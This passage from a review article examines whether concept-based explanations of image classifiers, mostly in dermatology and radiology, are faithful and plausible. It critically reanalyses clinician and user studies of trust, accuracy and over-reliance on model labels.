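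The explanations were more often plausible than implausible, but many were only partially plausible. CLIP generally had the highest share of plausible explanations, closely followed by ResNet models, and VGG models had the lowest. Canizales and colleagues suggest that VGG's result may come from errors in translating its features into CLIP's, not from the way it classifies images. Some of the most widely applicable explanations were strange, such as "fairy" and "coal" for satellite images of crops.

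Gemini judged words without seeing the images, so it couldn't check whether a concept was visible. "Wheels" would count as plausible for a car even if the photograph didn't show any. Gemini also had to interpret ambiguous words. "Rack" appeared in explanations for deer, where it presumably meant antlers, but a judge could reasonably take it to mean a shelf.

Another problem is that Gemini's instructions define a concept as relevant if its presence gives useful information about the class, with "wet" as an example for "ship". But Canizales and colleagues describe water in images of ships as a spurious cue. Gemini would probably class water as relevant, so the test could miss the kind of shortcut it is supposed to find.

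The rule for negative concepts is also lenient. One explanation for ships gave "bay" a positive sign and "velvet" a negative one. If Gemini classed "bay" as relevant and "velvet" as irrelevant, this explanation counts as fully plausible under the rule, but few people would accept the absence of velvet as a reason to call something a ship.

Gemini replaced a human annotator in the tedious task of sorting a vocabulary list. That task is very different from reading an explanation next to an image, as a clinician would. Before using this method in medicine, researchers would need to compare Gemini's sorting with that of several clinicians on the same concepts.

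### Ratings from one to three clinicians

Some medical papers report studies in which clinicians judge the explanations, but these involve very few clinicians. *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (2025) describes a study in which three board-certified dermatologists each reviewed one report about the system and five about individual lesions, then answered rating-scale and open questions. They found the system's measurements of features such as asymmetry and colour consistent with physicians' intuition. But they had no other explanations to compare these with, so they might have approved of any tidy report that used familiar terms.

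In *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) had a radiologist with more than ten years of experience score explanations from their concept bottleneck model, XpertXAI, and five other methods. XpertXAI predicts 17 findings from a chest x-ray, such as "mass" and "irregular hilum", and shows the two with the highest scores. The radiologist scored each method's explanations for the same 60 x-rays, 40 with lung cancer and 20 healthy, from 0 (fully clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully clinically relevant).

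The three heatmap methods mostly scored 0, often because they highlighted clear areas of lung or places outside the lungs. A concept model that learns its concepts without expert input often scored 2 or 3 on cancers, but did worse on healthy lungs. XpertXAI scored 3 on every healthy image and most of the cancers. The radiologist's only criticism was that it sometimes confused masses with nodules.

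The difference between XpertXAI and the heatmaps is large, but the comparison favoured XpertXAI in several ways. The paper says "our expert radiologist" grouped report phrases into XpertXAI's concepts, and uses the same phrase for whoever scored the explanations. If this was one person, they were rating their own vocabulary. The formats also differed, so the radiologist could probably tell the methods apart. The other concept model showed five concepts to XpertXAI's two, which gave it more chances to include a wrong one. In one case, the other model correctly found a mass but also listed a consolidation that wasn't there, and scored 2. XpertXAI also has only one concept for healthy lungs, "unremarkable", which nearly repeats the label.

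### The dermatologist study

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser et al., 2024) is the most detailed study of whether a model gives the same reasons as clinicians. Its classifier resembles a concept bottleneck model with a fixed label head. It looks for 18 characteristics of melanomas and nevi, and outputs "melanoma" if it finds at least two of the melanoma characteristics. For training, 14 dermatologists annotated 3,611 images with these characteristics and marked where they appeared.

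The study had three phases, at least two weeks apart.

| Phase | What clinicians saw | What they recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Image | Diagnosis, reasons, regions, confidence |
| 2 | Image and the model's diagnosis | Diagnosis, confidence, trust in the model's diagnosis |
| 3 | Image, the model's diagnosis and its explanation | Diagnosis, confidence, trust in the model's diagnosis |

The explanation listed the characteristics, outlined where the model had found them, and indicated whether the evidence for them was strong. Of the 116 clinicians who finished the study, 82 were board-certified dermatologists, 33 were residents and one was a nurse consultant. Seven had joined at phase 2 from a pilot study. Each clinician saw 15 images, including one repeat, and nobody told them that the same images would return in each phase. Chanda and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis plan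 before collecting the data.

#### Overlap between reasons

In phase 1, clinicians chose their reasons from the same list of characteristics that the model used. Chanda and colleagues compared the two sets with the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

overlap = 2 × shared reasons / (clinician's reasons + model's reasons)

Suppose a clinician picks grey patterns, white lines and irregular vessels as reasons, while the model's explanation lists grey patterns and black dots. Only grey patterns appear in both, so the overlap is 2 × 1/(3 + 2) = 0.4.

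| Comparison | Mean overlap |
|---|---|
| Model and clinician, both "melanoma" | 0.46 |
| Model and clinician, both "nevus" | 0.23 |
| Model and clinician, all images | 0.27 |
| Two clinicians, same image | 0.28 |

Chanda and colleagues describe this as strong alignment. An overlap of 0.27 is low in absolute terms, but clinicians' reasons overlapped with one another's about as much, so it would be unreasonable to expect a much higher score. Still, the medians were close to zero in both comparisons, so about half of the pairs shared almost no reasons.

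The averages also mix agreement about reasons with agreement about the diagnosis. The list has separate characteristics for melanomas and nevi, so two readers who disagree on the diagnosis will rarely share a reason. The published averages imply that overlap was close to zero when the model and the clinician disagreed. The figures for matching diagnoses are therefore a better measure of agreement about reasons.

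The mean overlap between the model's heatmaps and the clinicians' outlines was 0.48, compared with 0.39 for an ordinary classifier. Part of this advantage comes from training, which penalised the model when its heatmaps differed from the annotators' outlines.

#### Trust, confidence and accuracy

Chanda and colleagues report that adding explanations increased trust by 17.5% and confidence by 12.3%, but these figures make the changes seem larger than they were. Their published averages imply that both rose by about 3.5%, trust from about 6.72 to 6.95 on a ten-point scale and confidence from about 7.52 to 7.78.

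The discrepancy probably arises because they averaged the percentage change for each image. If one rating rises from 2 to 4 and another falls from 4 to 2, the changes are +100% and −50%, which average +25% even though the mean rating is unchanged. Everyone also saw the explanations last, so growing familiarity with the system may account for some of the increase.

Clinicians' accuracy rose from 66.2% without the model to 72.3% when they saw its diagnosis, then to 73.2% when they also saw its explanation. The second increase was not statistically significant. With explanations, clinicians agreed with the model slightly more often, up from 77.1% to 79.5%. When the model was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, but this could be due to chance.

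The study also tested whether clinicians trusted the model more when its reasons overlapped with their own. When the clinician and the model made the same diagnosis, the correlation between overlap and trust was 0.09 overall, 0.23 for melanomas and −0.10 for nevi. Even for melanomas, overlap accounts for about 5% of the variation in how clinicians ranked their trust. Trust depended much more on whether clinicians agreed with the diagnosis, averaging 7.55 when they did and 4.80 when they didn't.

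Researchers use both overlap and trust as evidence of plausibility, but these results suggest that neither is a good substitute for the other. A clinician may be convinced by a reason they wouldn't have picked, and may trust a diagnosis without paying much attention to the reasons. The study did not ask clinicians to rate the explanations directly.

### What other clinicians thought

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Most tested heatmaps and similar methods. Only six used concept-based explanations, and two of those used concept bottlenecks.

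The largest of the concept-based studies, by Bashir and colleagues, involved 46 clinicians at six hospitals. The clinicians saw assessments of fetal ultrasound scans explained through anatomical landmarks and image quality, and judged the explanations useful in about three-quarters of cases. The other studies that the review describes in detail were much smaller. In a study by Storås and colleagues, five gastroenterologists preferred concept-based explanations to heatmaps. Hamm and colleagues tested an interactive concept-based system for prostate scans with seven radiologists and found positive results for understanding and trust.

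For comparison, ten radiologists in another prostate study rated heatmap-style explanations poorly for trust and understandability, mainly because the heatmaps marked the wrong places. Ud Din and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that the type of explanation matters. That seems likely, but the contrast is only suggestive because the studies used different radiologists, models and designs.

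Studies in this field are typically small, with a median of 10 clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias. They automatically gave that rating to any study with fewer than 10 clinicians, a threshold they acknowledge is somewhat arbitrary. The studies with five and seven clinicians therefore count as high-risk, while the fetal ultrasound study was one of only eight rated low-risk.

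Favourable ratings also don't show that clinicians understood what they saw. One study in the review tested 27 ophthalmologists on six types of output and found that they often overestimated their understanding.

### Who judges, and what they already know

#### Disagreement among annotators

When experts disagree, researchers have to decide whose reasons count as correct. Chanda and colleagues had at least two dermatologists annotate each lesion and kept every characteristic any of them selected. One annotator chose "melanoma simulator", a nevus that looks like a melanoma, for most of the nevi. That label became the model's most common reason for diagnosing a nevus, and many clinicians in the study disagreed with it. Chanda and colleagues think this may be why overlap wasn't associated with higher trust for nevi.

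Keeping only the characteristics that both annotators chose would have removed one person's habits, but also many valid observations. An explanation's agreement with annotations depends partly on how researchers combine them. If one annotator lists grey patterns and white lines, and the other lists white lines and black dots, keeping every characteristic that either chose gives three reasons, while keeping only those that both chose gives one. An explanation that lists all three would be perfect by the first rule but two-thirds wrong by the second.

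#### Experts and lay people

Lay people can judge whether a bird has a red wing, but not whether a pigment network is atypical or whether that suggests melanoma. The largest and most rigorously designed study in Ud Din and colleagues' review had 118 participants who weren't medical experts, so its results may not apply to clinicians.

Experts also differ. In Chanda and colleagues' study, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy tended to gain slightly more accuracy from the explanations (a correlation of 0.2). Those who rarely used dermoscopy had the highest accuracy with the diagnosis alone and the largest drop when they also saw explanations. Some dermatologists describe lesions with metaphors and others with plain geometric terms, so a specialist could find an explanation implausible because it uses the less familiar vocabulary, even if they would agree with its content.

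#### Seeing the answer first

People who know the diagnosis can look for features that support it. The dermatologists who annotated Chanda and colleagues' training images knew the true diagnosis and had to explain it. This kept misdiagnoses out of the data, but the annotations may include features that the dermatologists would have overlooked or interpreted differently if they had not known the diagnosis.

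The clinicians in phase 1 gave their reasons before seeing any of the model's output, so it couldn't influence them. The overlap figures are therefore a fairly clean measure of agreement. The trust ratings are less clean because clinicians saw the model's diagnosis first, and their ratings depended heavily on whether they agreed with it.

Explanations can cause a similar bias. Chanda and colleagues note that a dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature in a highlighted area will assume the model used it, even though the model may have responded to something else in that area. Naming the concept reduces this guesswork, but a clinician told to expect an atypical network may still be more likely to see one.

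### What a plausibility study should report

A study should state how many people rated the explanations, what their expertise was, and whether any of them helped build the system. The number of ratings is not enough, since Rafferty and colleagues' 360 ratings all reflect one radiologist's opinion. Chanda and colleagues tested changes in trust across 1,714 pairs of ratings, but each clinician contributed about 15 pairs. If some clinicians were generally more impressed than others, treating the pairs as independent makes the results look more certain than they are.

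A plausibility study should also describe what raters saw and in what order. Ideally, raters would record their own diagnosis and reasons before seeing the explanation, then rate the explanation separately from the model's diagnosis. The exact questions matter because raters may answer "Is this concept present?", "Is it a good reason for the diagnosis?" and "Do you trust the model?" differently. Showing some images twice would measure each rater's consistency, and Chanda and colleagues repeated one image per clinician to do this.

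Ratings need a control, and a useful one would be an explanation taken from another image with the same diagnosis. If dermatologists find a different melanoma's reasons just as convincing, they are judging whether the reasons suit melanoma in general rather than the lesion in front of them. For measures of overlap, the natural comparison is agreement between clinicians on the same images. Researchers should publish the individual annotations as well as the combined version, so that others can try a different rule for combining them.

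Studies should report plausibility ratings separately for correct and incorrect predictions, because Jin and colleagues' criterion of informative plausibility requires explanations to look less reasonable when the model is wrong. If errors were rare, an average rating of about 4 out of 5 could mean that clinicians gave explanations of correct predictions a 4 and those of incorrect ones a 2, or that they gave everything a 4. Only the first pattern would help a clinician notice a mistake. Since an accurate model makes few errors, a study may need to include extra misclassified images to tell the two patterns apart.

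## Do concept explanations help people make better decisions?

A convincing explanation makes people more likely to accept the model's label. This can correct a clinician's mistake, but it can also lead a clinician who would have been right to accept a wrong diagnosis.

Suppose a dermatologist and a model separately classify the same 100 moles, with these invented results.

| Who is right | Moles |
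|---|---|
| Both | 62 |
| Only the model | 18 |
| Only the dermatologist | 12 |
| Neither | 8 |

Alone, the dermatologist classifies 74 moles correctly and the model classifies 80. If the dermatologist sees the model's labels and accepts half of those they disagree with, regardless of whether the labels are correct, the total is 77. An explanation that persuaded the dermatologist to accept every label would raise the total to 80, the same as the model alone. An explanation that showed which labels to reject could raise it to 92. If the model were less accurate than the dermatologist, accepting every label would lower the total.

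*Over-reliance* is following the model when your own judgement would have been better, and *under-reliance* is ignoring it when its answer would have been better.

To find out whether concepts help, researchers need to compare people who work without AI, people who see only the model's label, people who also see its concepts, and people who can change those concepts. They also need to include cases that the model gets wrong. Without a label-only group, any benefit of the label looks like a benefit of the explanation. For example, Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% when they worked alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The heatmap added 0.8 percentage points, but it would have appeared to add 6 if the study had not measured accuracy with the prediction alone.

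### The sparrow study

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) compared all four conditions. They recruited people online to sort photographs of two similar species, Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow, and analysed the answers of 342 participants. Each participant saw ten photographs, eight of which the model classified correctly, and received no feedback on their answers.

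The model was a CBM with six concepts, such as "striped chest" and "white throat". Participants in the concept groups saw each concept as a box, blue if the model had detected it and grey if it hadn't. In the editable version, clicking a box switched its concept on or off and updated the label.

| What participants saw | Accuracy, all photographs | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
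| Photograph and label | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Photograph, label and concepts | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Photograph, label and editable concepts | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The approximate figures follow from the other two columns, and rounding could put them off by four or five points.

Both concept groups were significantly more accurate than the unaided group, and the label-only group was not. However, neither concept group was significantly more accurate than the label-only group, which is the comparison that measures the effect of the explanation, so these results don't establish that concepts work better than labels alone. Anyone who copied the model every time would have scored 80%, and the concept groups did only slightly better than that.

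The last two columns suggest that most of the benefit came from following the model when it was right. When it was wrong, all three groups with AI support did worse than the unaided group. These differences suggest over-reliance on the model, but they were not significant, partly because each participant saw only two photographs the model got wrong.

#### People who never edited

Of the 86 people who could edit the concepts, 30 (35%) never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded these 30 people, the group's accuracy rose to 86%, significantly higher than the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.049). The improvement came mostly from photographs that the model got wrong, where accuracy rose from 60% to 65%.

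Self-selection could bias this comparison, because people who edit concepts may also look at the photographs more carefully, and there was no way to remove equally careless people from the label-only group. The published averages imply that the 30 non-editors were right about 77% of the time. The group with fixed concepts saw the same information and scored 82%, so the non-editors may well have been less attentive. With only 30 people, though, the gap could be due to chance.

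Bogani and colleagues accept that self-selection may explain part of the result, but doubt that it explains all of it. They point out that leaving out non-editors brought no comparable improvement in a second study, which used emails. However, their supplementary figures show some improvement there too. With non-editors left out, the editable group's odds of a correct answer rose from 1.65 to 2.04 times the unaided group's in the email study, and from 1.98 to 2.69 times in the sparrow study.

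The best evidence that editing helps comes from comparing the same people's answers with and without edits. Among participants who edited at least once, the odds of a correct answer were nearly three times as high on photographs where they made an edit. Differences between careful and careless people can't easily explain this, although the same person may try harder on some photographs than on others. The edits were also sensible, since participants changed 33% of the wrong concepts but only 5% of the right ones. A cleaner test would require everyone in one randomly chosen group to review the concepts before answering.

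#### What else the concept groups received

The concept groups also had an advantage that didn't depend on the model. Their instructions listed the six features, said which species each one indicated, and showed where on the bird to look. The other two groups saw only three example photographs of each species. The concept groups' instructions could have improved their accuracy even if the model's concept predictions were useless. A fifth group with the same instructions but no AI would show how much of the gain came from the instructions.

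Some of the concept names also differed from what the model had learned, because Bogani and colleagues reworded the labels to make them clearer. A score trained on the annotation "brown crown" appeared as "crested head", and one trained on nape colour appeared as "warm-coloured eyebrow". Participants may still have benefited from checking the named features on the bird, so an explanation could be useful without being faithful to the model.

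In other ways, the test was unusually favourable to concepts. Bogani and colleagues took two steps that most studies using CUB omit: they used only photographs that showed all the relevant body parts, and they checked the concept annotations by hand.

The study also excluded 38% of the people recruited, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 people who failed, 130 were in the unaided group and only 9 were in the group with editable concepts. If the exclusions removed the least careful people, the unaided group's 73% is too high and the study understates the benefit of AI support. The uneven exclusions also make the groups less comparable than random assignment normally would.

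### Emails and trust

In the email study, 363 participants judged whether messages were legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure" and "operational tone". Accuracy was 76% unaided, 81% with the label, and 83% with either fixed or editable concepts. All three kinds of support helped, but none was significantly better than the others. Participants were about as accurate on emails where they edited a concept (82%) as on those where they didn't (83%).

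Fixed concepts seemed to protect people from the model's mistakes. On emails that the model got wrong, participants who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label (p = 0.047). There was no such effect in the sparrow study.

Bogani and colleagues suggest that concept explanations help most when people find the task difficult and the concepts easy to recognise. Two of the researchers independently annotated the concepts and agreed on 90% of them for the birds but only 74% for the emails, so the email concepts were harder to judge. The suggestion is plausible, but the bird and email tasks differ in many other ways.

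Overall trust in the model did not differ significantly between the groups in either study. When Bogani and colleagues excluded the non-editors, people with editable concepts agreed less than the label-only group with one of eight statements, that the system could do better than a novice human. Their median rating on a seven-point scale was 4 instead of 5 for birds, and 3.5 instead of 4 for emails. This slightly lower trust may be reasonable, because the model was wrong on a fifth of the items and people who check the concepts are more likely to notice its errors.

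Visible errors can also lead people to reject a correct label. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow study, people with fixed concepts tended to accept correct labels less often when more of the concepts were wrong, while people with editable concepts showed no such tendency. The difference between the groups was just significant (p = 0.042), but neither trend was significant by itself. If the effect is real, wrong concepts cause under-reliance, and letting people correct them reduces it.

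### Dermatology experts

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested a concept bottleneck model with 12 doctors, consultants and trainees who had expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten SkinCon images as malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a benign growth. The model was 88% accurate on its test set but only 70% on these ten images. Everyone saw the model's label and concepts and could adjust each concept with a slider. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps.

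Seven of the 12 participants made 93 interventions in total. On images where participants intervened, they agreed with the model's original label 65.6% of the time, compared with 81.8% on the other images (p = 0.03). Furby and colleagues note that the lower figure is closer to the model's accuracy of 70%, and conclude that intervening helped people calibrate their trust.

This conclusion has two problems. A person can agree with 70% of a model's labels and still be accepting wrong labels and rejecting correct ones. People may also have disagreed with the label before they adjusted the concepts, since doubting a label gives them more reason to adjust them.

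Accuracy is a better indication of whether trust was well placed, and it barely differed between participants who intervened (78.6%) and those who didn't (78.0%). Participants with saliency maps scored 81.7%, compared with 75.0% for those without, but with six people in each group this difference was not significant either.

The experts did better than the model, but they might have done just as well without it. As Bogani and colleagues point out, the study had no unaided group, no label-only group and no group with fixed concepts, so it can't show whether the label, the concepts or the sliders made any difference.

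Only 14 of the experts' 93 interventions changed the model's label. The interventions generally maintained or improved the accuracy of the concept predictions, but the model's diagnoses mostly did not improve. In automated tests, by contrast, replacing predicted concepts with their true values often makes the label more accurate. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model weights concepts differently than people would. Leakage is another possible cause.

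Furby and colleagues also ran a larger study in which 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. This study did include label-only groups. Adding concepts raised accuracy from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one. The combined result was significant on a one-tailed test (p = 0.042), but would not be on the more common two-tailed test.

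Interventions did not significantly improve accuracy in blackjack. With the accurate model, people who intervened agreed with it more often but played slightly worse. Furby and colleagues interpret this as over-trust, but 14 moves are limited evidence for that conclusion. Bogani and colleagues also criticise the sliders, because most people would struggle to explain what it means for a yes-or-no fact about a card to be 60% true.

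*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of experts, had a more positive result. It found that concept explanations raised the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% with the label alone to 82.7%. However, everyone saw the label-only version first, so practice may account for some of the gain.

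### Explanations that don't match the reader's reasoning

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) is a useful comparison because it studies a model without named concepts. The model estimates the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of the head by finding regions that resemble parts of its training images. Its explanation shows the matching regions side by side.

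Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated gestational age from 65 images in three stages, at least a day apart. They worked first without the model, then with its estimates, and finally with its explanations too. Sonographers normally measure the head, but here they had to judge by eye, so they were not experts in this task.

The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days when they worked alone to 15.7 days when they saw the model's estimates. It was 14.3 days when they saw explanations as well, but this further drop was not significant. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so on average the clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates.

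The averages don't show how much results differed between clinicians. With explanations, six clinicians improved by up to 7.1 days and four got worse by up to 4.6 days. Some of this variation would probably have occurred if they had repeated the task without explanations, but no group did this.

*Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (Nicolson, 2024), an earlier account of the study, concluded that explanations can reduce trust and performance when they don't match the user's reasoning. The journal version's conclusion is more tentative. Agreement with statements of trust fell by an average of 0.3 points on a five-point scale, but the change was not significant for any single statement.

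The idea that a mismatch was responsible comes mainly from the clinicians' comments. One said the highlighted areas often had nothing to do with the test image. Another lost interest in the model's opinion after seeing the explanations, and this person's average error rose by 4.4 days. These comments fit the idea but don't test it. Researchers could test it more directly by checking whether clinicians did worse on images where the model highlighted different regions from those they had marked as most useful in the first stage.

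#### Measuring over-reliance

A model's estimate of a quantity such as age is rarely exactly right, so Nicolson and colleagues define reliance by whether the model's estimate was closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate. If it was, a clinician who moves towards it is relying on the model appropriately, and one who doesn't is under-relying. Moving towards the model's estimate when it wasn't closer is over-reliance.

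Under this definition, following the model can count as over-reliance even when it improves the clinician's estimate. Suppose a fetus is 22 weeks old, the clinician first estimates 21 weeks and the model predicts 23.5. If the clinician then changes the estimate to 22, that counts as over-reliance because the model's error was larger than the clinician's initial error, even though the new estimate is exactly right.

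Nicolson reports that when clinicians saw only the model's estimates, they over-relied on the model (followed it when it was worse than they were) for 12% of images and under-relied on it (ignored it when it was better) for 22%. With explanations, the figures were 10% and 20%. Appropriate reliance rose from 66% to 69%, but not significantly. Under-reliance was more common in this task partly because the model was much more accurate than the clinicians, which left fewer opportunities for over-reliance.

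### Does plausibility predict good use?

The ultrasound study gives some support to the idea that people benefit from explanations they like. Clinicians who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to reduce their error more (a correlation of 0.74). Nothing that Nicolson and colleagues measured before the final stage predicted who would benefit.

But persuasion alone might explain this correlation. The model was much more accurate than the clinicians, so an explanation that persuaded them to follow the model would usually reduce their error, even if it contained no useful information. One clinician who praised the explanations for improving trust and understanding went from agreeing with the model on 49% of images to 98%, and their average error fell by 7.1 days. With a less accurate model, the same change in behaviour could have increased the error.

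In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, 24 of the 33 studies that directly measured trust found that explanations increased it, and 25 of the 33 that measured understanding found that it improved. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions, and their results were less encouraging. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the two that found harm, clinicians followed the model in 86% of the cases where the researchers had deliberately made its prediction wrong.

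Both of the successful studies used explanations designed to make people question the model, for example by presenting arguments for opposing diagnoses. Most of the explanations in the review were heatmaps, so the results may not apply to concept-based explanations. Still, they suggest that researchers who want to prevent over-reliance should design explanations for that purpose, rather than assume that explanations clinicians find clear and convincing will prevent it.

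None of these studies directly tests whether the plausibility of a concept explanation predicts good decisions. Bogani and colleagues measured trust once, at the end, and Furby and colleagues asked about the explanations in general. In a direct test, clinicians would diagnose each case, see and rate the explanation, then diagnose the case again. High ratings should go with changes from wrong diagnoses to right ones if plausible explanations are useful, but with changes towards the model's label, whether right or wrong, if they are merely persuasive.

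## What follows when faithfulness and plausibility disagree?

A faithfulness check compares an explanation with the model, while a plausibility judgement compares it with human knowledge. If the model reaches its label in a way that people wouldn't, an explanation can pass one test and fail the other, and the right response depends on which one it fails.

### Four combinations

Suppose again that dermatologists at one clinic place a ruler beside suspicious moles, so a ruler predicts melanoma well in that clinic's photographs. The toy model gives one of these moles an "atypical network" score of 0.8 and a melanoma probability of 0.56. The pigment network is borderline, so a dermatologist could easily accept the word "atypical". But when someone crops out the ruler, the score falls to 0.1 and the probability to 0.24. The explanation was plausible even though the score depended mostly on the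 ruler.

Now suppose another model has "ruler" in its concept list and reaches the same logit for the same photograph.

| Term | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Ruler | +1.30 |
| Irregular streaks | +0.70 |
| Atypical network | +0.30 |
| Blue-whitish veil | +0.15 |
| Constant | −2.20 |
| Melanoma logit | 0.25 |

A dermatologist would reject a ruler as a reason to diagnose melanoma. But if the ruler score does respond to the ruler, the explanation is faithful and shows the developer what to fix. The developer could crop the rulers out of the photographs or add pictures of harmless moles with rulers beside them.

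| Model responded to | Explanation lists | Faithful | Plausible | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Network | Yes | Yes | The dermatologist can weigh the real reason |
| Ruler | Network | No | Yes | The fault goes unnoticed |
| Ruler | Ruler | Yes | No | The developer can find the fault |
| Network | Ruler | No | No | The dermatologist may distrust a sound model |

The dermatologist sees what the explanation lists, but not what the model responded to. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 sources on evaluating explanations, makes the same point about heatmaps. When a heatmap looks wrong, people can't tell whether the fault lies in the model or in the method that produced it, and both could be faulty even when the heatmap looks right.

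A typical medical CBM can't list the ruler in its explanations, because its concepts all come from a clinical checklist. Its faults can show up only as odd scores or weights. Restricting the vocabulary to sensible medical terms therefore makes the explanations look better even if the model's reasoning is no better. Adding "ruler" to the list would help, although the network score could still carry some information about the ruler.

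### The double role of concept accuracy

Concept accuracy is hard to classify as a test of faithfulness or plausibility. It measures agreement with human annotators, which suggests plausibility, but Schmalwasser and colleagues base their definition of faithfulness on almost the same comparison, between the scores and the true concepts.

This is less confusing if we separate two claims that people read into a line such as "atypical network, +1.60":

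- The score means what its name says.
- The model reached the label through the score.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give a general reason for being this specific. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, so it can only be judged against a definite claim, and explanations often leave that claim unclear. Highlighted words in a text, for example, could mean that the prediction depends on those words or that those words are enough to support it. They show that three common measures of faithfulness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They studied highlighted inputs and importance scores, not concepts. Concepts add more ambiguity because their names may be wrong.

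*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses a similar problem in networks built from named modules. A diagram can show exactly which modules ran and in what order, even though one of them doesn't do what its name suggests. Jacovi and Goldberg say that such a diagram describes the computation truthfully but doesn't match what people expect from the names, whereas other researchers had called these diagrams unfaithful. They call an explanation *aligned* and faithful if it is true to the computation and also matches those expectations.

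Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, divide an explanation into evidence taken from the model and an interpretation that gives the evidence meaning. In the mole example, the score of 0.8 and its weight are evidence, and "this mole has an atypical network" is an interpretation, which can be wrong even if the score and weight are correct.

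The two claims can fail separately.

| | Label reached through the score | Label reached another way |
|---|---|---|
| **Score means what its name says** | The explanation is right | The concept is a true description of the mole but not the reason for the label |
| **Score means something else** | The score is a real cause with the wrong name | The concept is neither a true description nor the reason |

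The "network" score that tracks the ruler does affect the diagnosis, but its name is wrong. The earlier table lists its explanation as unfaithful because a dermatologist would take the name as the reason for the diagnosis. The version of MICA without a bottleneck can have the opposite problem, since its concept scores may describe the lesion correctly but don't feed into the diagnosis.

Concept accuracy tests only whether a score measures the concept it is named after, and how well it tests this depends on the annotations. The annotations are the ground truth for Schmalwasser and colleagues' artificial images, but for moles they are a person's judgement. If that person is reliable, a score that agrees with their judgement is probably correct as well as plausible.

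Other clinicians may also disagree with the annotators about what is plausible. One of Chanda and colleagues' annotators labelled most of the nevi "melanoma simulator", and a model could match those labels but still fail to convince many dermatologists.

Even with perfect annotations, concept accuracy can underrate useful concept scores, just as it can overrate poor ones. One of Schmalwasser and colleagues' models learned its concepts from images that looked similar to the target images but contained several shapes instead of one. Its concept accuracy on the target images was only 70%, yet the fixed rule that maps concepts to classes was 99% accurate when applied to its scores. The scores probably ranked the concepts well but often fell on the wrong side of the cut-off for "present".

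### What training on clinicians' labels can't prove

Training a concept predictor on clinicians' annotations tends to make its explanations more plausible, because its scores move closer to what clinicians would say. But this training rewards correct scores regardless of how the predictor arrives at them.

Suppose dermatologists find an atypical pigment network in 50 of 100 moles. A ruler appears beside 45 of those 50 and beside 5 of the other 50. One predictor detects only the ruler, while another examines the pigment network and makes some mistakes.

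| Predictor | Concept accuracy, original photographs | Concept accuracy, rulers cropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Detects the ruler | 90% | 50% |
| Examines the network | 85% | 85% |

On the original photographs, training would favour the ruler detector because it agrees with the dermatologists more often, and its explanations would also seem more plausible. Cropping out the rulers reveals the difference. Occlusion tests similarly showed that some bird models' scores barely depended on the named body part.

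A correct concept prediction for a particular image doesn't show that the explanation is faithful either. The ruler detector correctly identifies 45 of the 50 moles with atypical pigment networks, but in all 45 it responds to the ruler instead of the network. Checking faithfulness for a single image requires more than the annotations. An occlusion test could show whether the pigment network or the ruler changes the score, and an intervention could show whether the label depends on the score.

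Jacovi and Goldberg's later paper describes how training a model on human reasons can even hide the real reason for its prediction. In their invented example, a film review mentions the history of Iran and says the writer was disappointed by the film's length. One component of the model selects words from the review, and another predicts the sentiment from those words. The selector has learned to pick the words that people would choose as reasons. It could classify the review as negative because of "Iran", which the model associates with negative reviews, but pass on only "disappointed". A reader would then see a sensible reason and not find out about the bias.

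Jacovi and Goldberg also tested whether selected words can carry hidden information. They trained a separate classifier to predict a model's decision from only the positions of the selected words. On a news task with four classes, it was right between 35% and 42% of the time for three models, compared with 25% for guessing. As they acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the models used the positions, but nothing in the models' design prevented it. Leakage in a concept score works in much the same way.

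Clinicians' labels can still be useful, because better annotations can change what the model responds to as well as how its explanations look. For example, per-image bird labels made Saralajew and colleagues' small-patch model rely less on the head, but a localisation test was needed to show this.

### Should developers aim for plausible explanations?

Jacovi and Goldberg warn against confusing faithfulness with plausibility, and the warning extends to studies of whether explanations help people. They imagine a text classifier whose heatmap highlights random meaningful words when the prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and make better decisions, even though none of the heatmaps showed how the model worked.

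This example also shows a limit of Jin and colleagues' "informative plausibility", because the random heatmaps would meet that requirement perfectly. The heatmaps are in effect a confidence signal, which could be valuable in a clinic, but displaying it as a confidence score would be simpler and more honest.

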